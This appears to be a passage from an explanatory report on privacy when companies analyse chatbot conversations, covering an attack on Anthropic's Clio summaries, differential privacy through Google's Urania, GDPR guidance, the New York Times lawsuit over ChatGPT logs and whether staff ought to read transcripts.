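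Anthropic acknowledged the risk from this kind of attack and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It had also asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to examine the data from the 2026 studies before publication. With two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, they couldn't identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will also hide more of the rare failures.

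The audit doesn't settle the dispute, because the Imperial team worked only from finished summaries. Anthropic considered attackers who plant conversations but judged the method impractical, because they wouldn't know the research question or the study's dates in advance, and their conversations would have to get through random sampling, the minimum sizes and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know the details of a study, and that malicious users reportedly already send Claude very large numbers of conversations.

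The 65% figure probably overstates the risk in practice, since the target's conversation was always in the data. In a real study, random sampling would leave out most people's conversations. But the attack shows that several layers of instructions and filters can all fail at once, so a clean audit of one set of summaries doesn't guarantee that the next set is safe.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It requires that adding or removing one record should barely change the probability of any published result. In the standard definition,

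Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ,

where M is the procedure that produces the results, x and x′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and E is any set of possible results. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

Suppose δ is zero and the shop's summary has a 10% chance of mentioning a rare illness when one customer's conversation is left out. Including that conversation can raise the chance to at most about 11% if ε is 0.1, or about 27% if ε is 1. The guarantee covers one conversation, so it is weaker for a customer who has ten. For that customer, an ε of 0.1 allows as much total change as an ε of 1 does for a single conversation.

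*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to chatbot conversations. Its system summarises and groups conversations as Clio does, but chooses the group centres with a differentially private method. It then adds random noise to the size of each group and drops any group whose noisy size falls below a cut-off. It samples conversations from each remaining group, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the words with the highest noisy counts to the model that writes the group's summary. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for grouping, group sizes and keywords.

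If the part of ε used for group sizes is 0.5, noise typically changes the reported size by about three, which hardly matters for a group of 2,000 but could hide a group of three or make it look twice as large. The keyword list restricts reports more than the noise does. In most of Liu and colleagues' versions it has about 200 entries, and "Repair Charter" is unlikely to be one of them. Urania might therefore report that customers ask about "repairs" and "documents" without revealing that the Repair Charter doesn't exist.

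Google already uses Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) studies what people ask Google's image model, Nano Banana, to create or edit. It cites evaluations in which Urania's summaries beat non-private ones, but they don't measure how many rare failures the summaries leave out. *SHIP* (2026), which tests newer methods of this kind, excludes most other tools because they can't protect privacy this way throughout the process.

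Differential privacy protects only the published results. The company still stores the original conversations, and models still process them.

### Purpose, minimisation and deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits all four exposures. An organisation may collect personal data only for stated purposes, use only as much as those purposes require, and keep it in identifiable form only as long as necessary. If the shop reads conversations to improve its assistant, it needs a legal basis and has to tell customers. People can often demand that their data be deleted, which may include copies in a reviewer's notes or a classifier's test set.

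Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but the EDPB points out that anonymising personal data is itself a use of that data, so it needs a legal basis. An organisation that anonymises a copy must still delete the original on time. The EDPB also tells organisations not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if somebody could still identify the people in it.

In one of its examples, an online retailer sends extracts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The agency may be unable to identify the customers, but the retailer can, and the agency works on the retailer's behalf, so the extracts count as personal data for both. The same reasoning would apply if the shop sent transcripts without names to a company that runs an LLM judge for it.

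These guidelines are still a draft. The consultation ended on 30 October 2026, and the law firm SKW Schwarz notes that the EU is also discussing changes to the GDPR that concern the definition of personal data.

### The ChatGPT logs

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over the use of their articles, and they want ChatGPT logs as evidence of how often the model reproduces their work. In 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

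The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, but OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million and handed them over in December 2025. OpenAI had allegedly redacted so much that the sample was "unusable", according to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Sizov, 2026). The publishers also say that an OpenAI engineer testified about a separate collection of about 78 million anonymised conversations that the company was already using internally.

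In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's replies for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. For the shop, this means a promise to delete conversations after 30 days may not hold once somebody sues.

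### What providers do with conversations

The largest providers treat consumers and businesses differently when they study usage:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer conversations | Studies cover Free, Pro and Max plans | Figures cover Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans | Study covers requests to Nano Banana |
| Business conversations | Left out of the 2026 studies | Left out of the consumer figures and covered separately | Not a separate category in the study |
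| What researchers see | Descriptions and sizes of groups | Automatic labels and totals | Differentially private summaries |

Anthropic tells users that employees who study usage through Clio have no access to raw conversations. The rules for safety work are different. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues reported that Anthropic also ran Clio on some business traffic to look for misuse, except for certain accounts such as trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. When looking for misuse, Anthropic switched off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and could trace results back to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff could then read conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for breaking its rules.

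The shop's customers use a business service, so the 2026 studies wouldn't have included their conversations. Even if a provider did include them, its summaries probably wouldn't mention one shop's return window. The shop has to look for its own failures and take responsibility for its customers' privacy.

### Whether anyone should read them

Husain and Shankar advise reading transcripts because, they argue, people discover new kinds of failure by looking at real conversations. The evidence from privacy tools partly supports this. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's output as leads that need further checking, and Anthropic lets staff read conversations when it needs to determine whether someone broke its rules. A summary may mention the Repair Charter without showing that the assistant invented it.

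The objection to reading conversations is that people may tell an assistant things they would never tell a stranger. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). A clear notice would answer part of the complaint, though many customers won't read one. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some people may find even Clio invasive.

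The privacy objection is much stronger against routinely reading every conversation than against reading a small random sample. If people at the shop read a random 75 of its 100,000 weekly conversations, each conversation has a 0.075% chance of being read. A customer who writes once a month has about a 0.9% chance of having at least one conversation read in a year. An LLM judge that scans everything exposes every customer's words to another model, though perhaps to no person. Customers may reasonably disagree about which method they prefer.

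The shop can start with conversations that customers attach to a complaint, since those customers expect somebody to read them. This won't uncover failures that customers never notice. To find those, the shop can draw a random sample of conversations, tell customers about it in the chat window and let them opt out, although each opt-out makes the sample slightly less representative.
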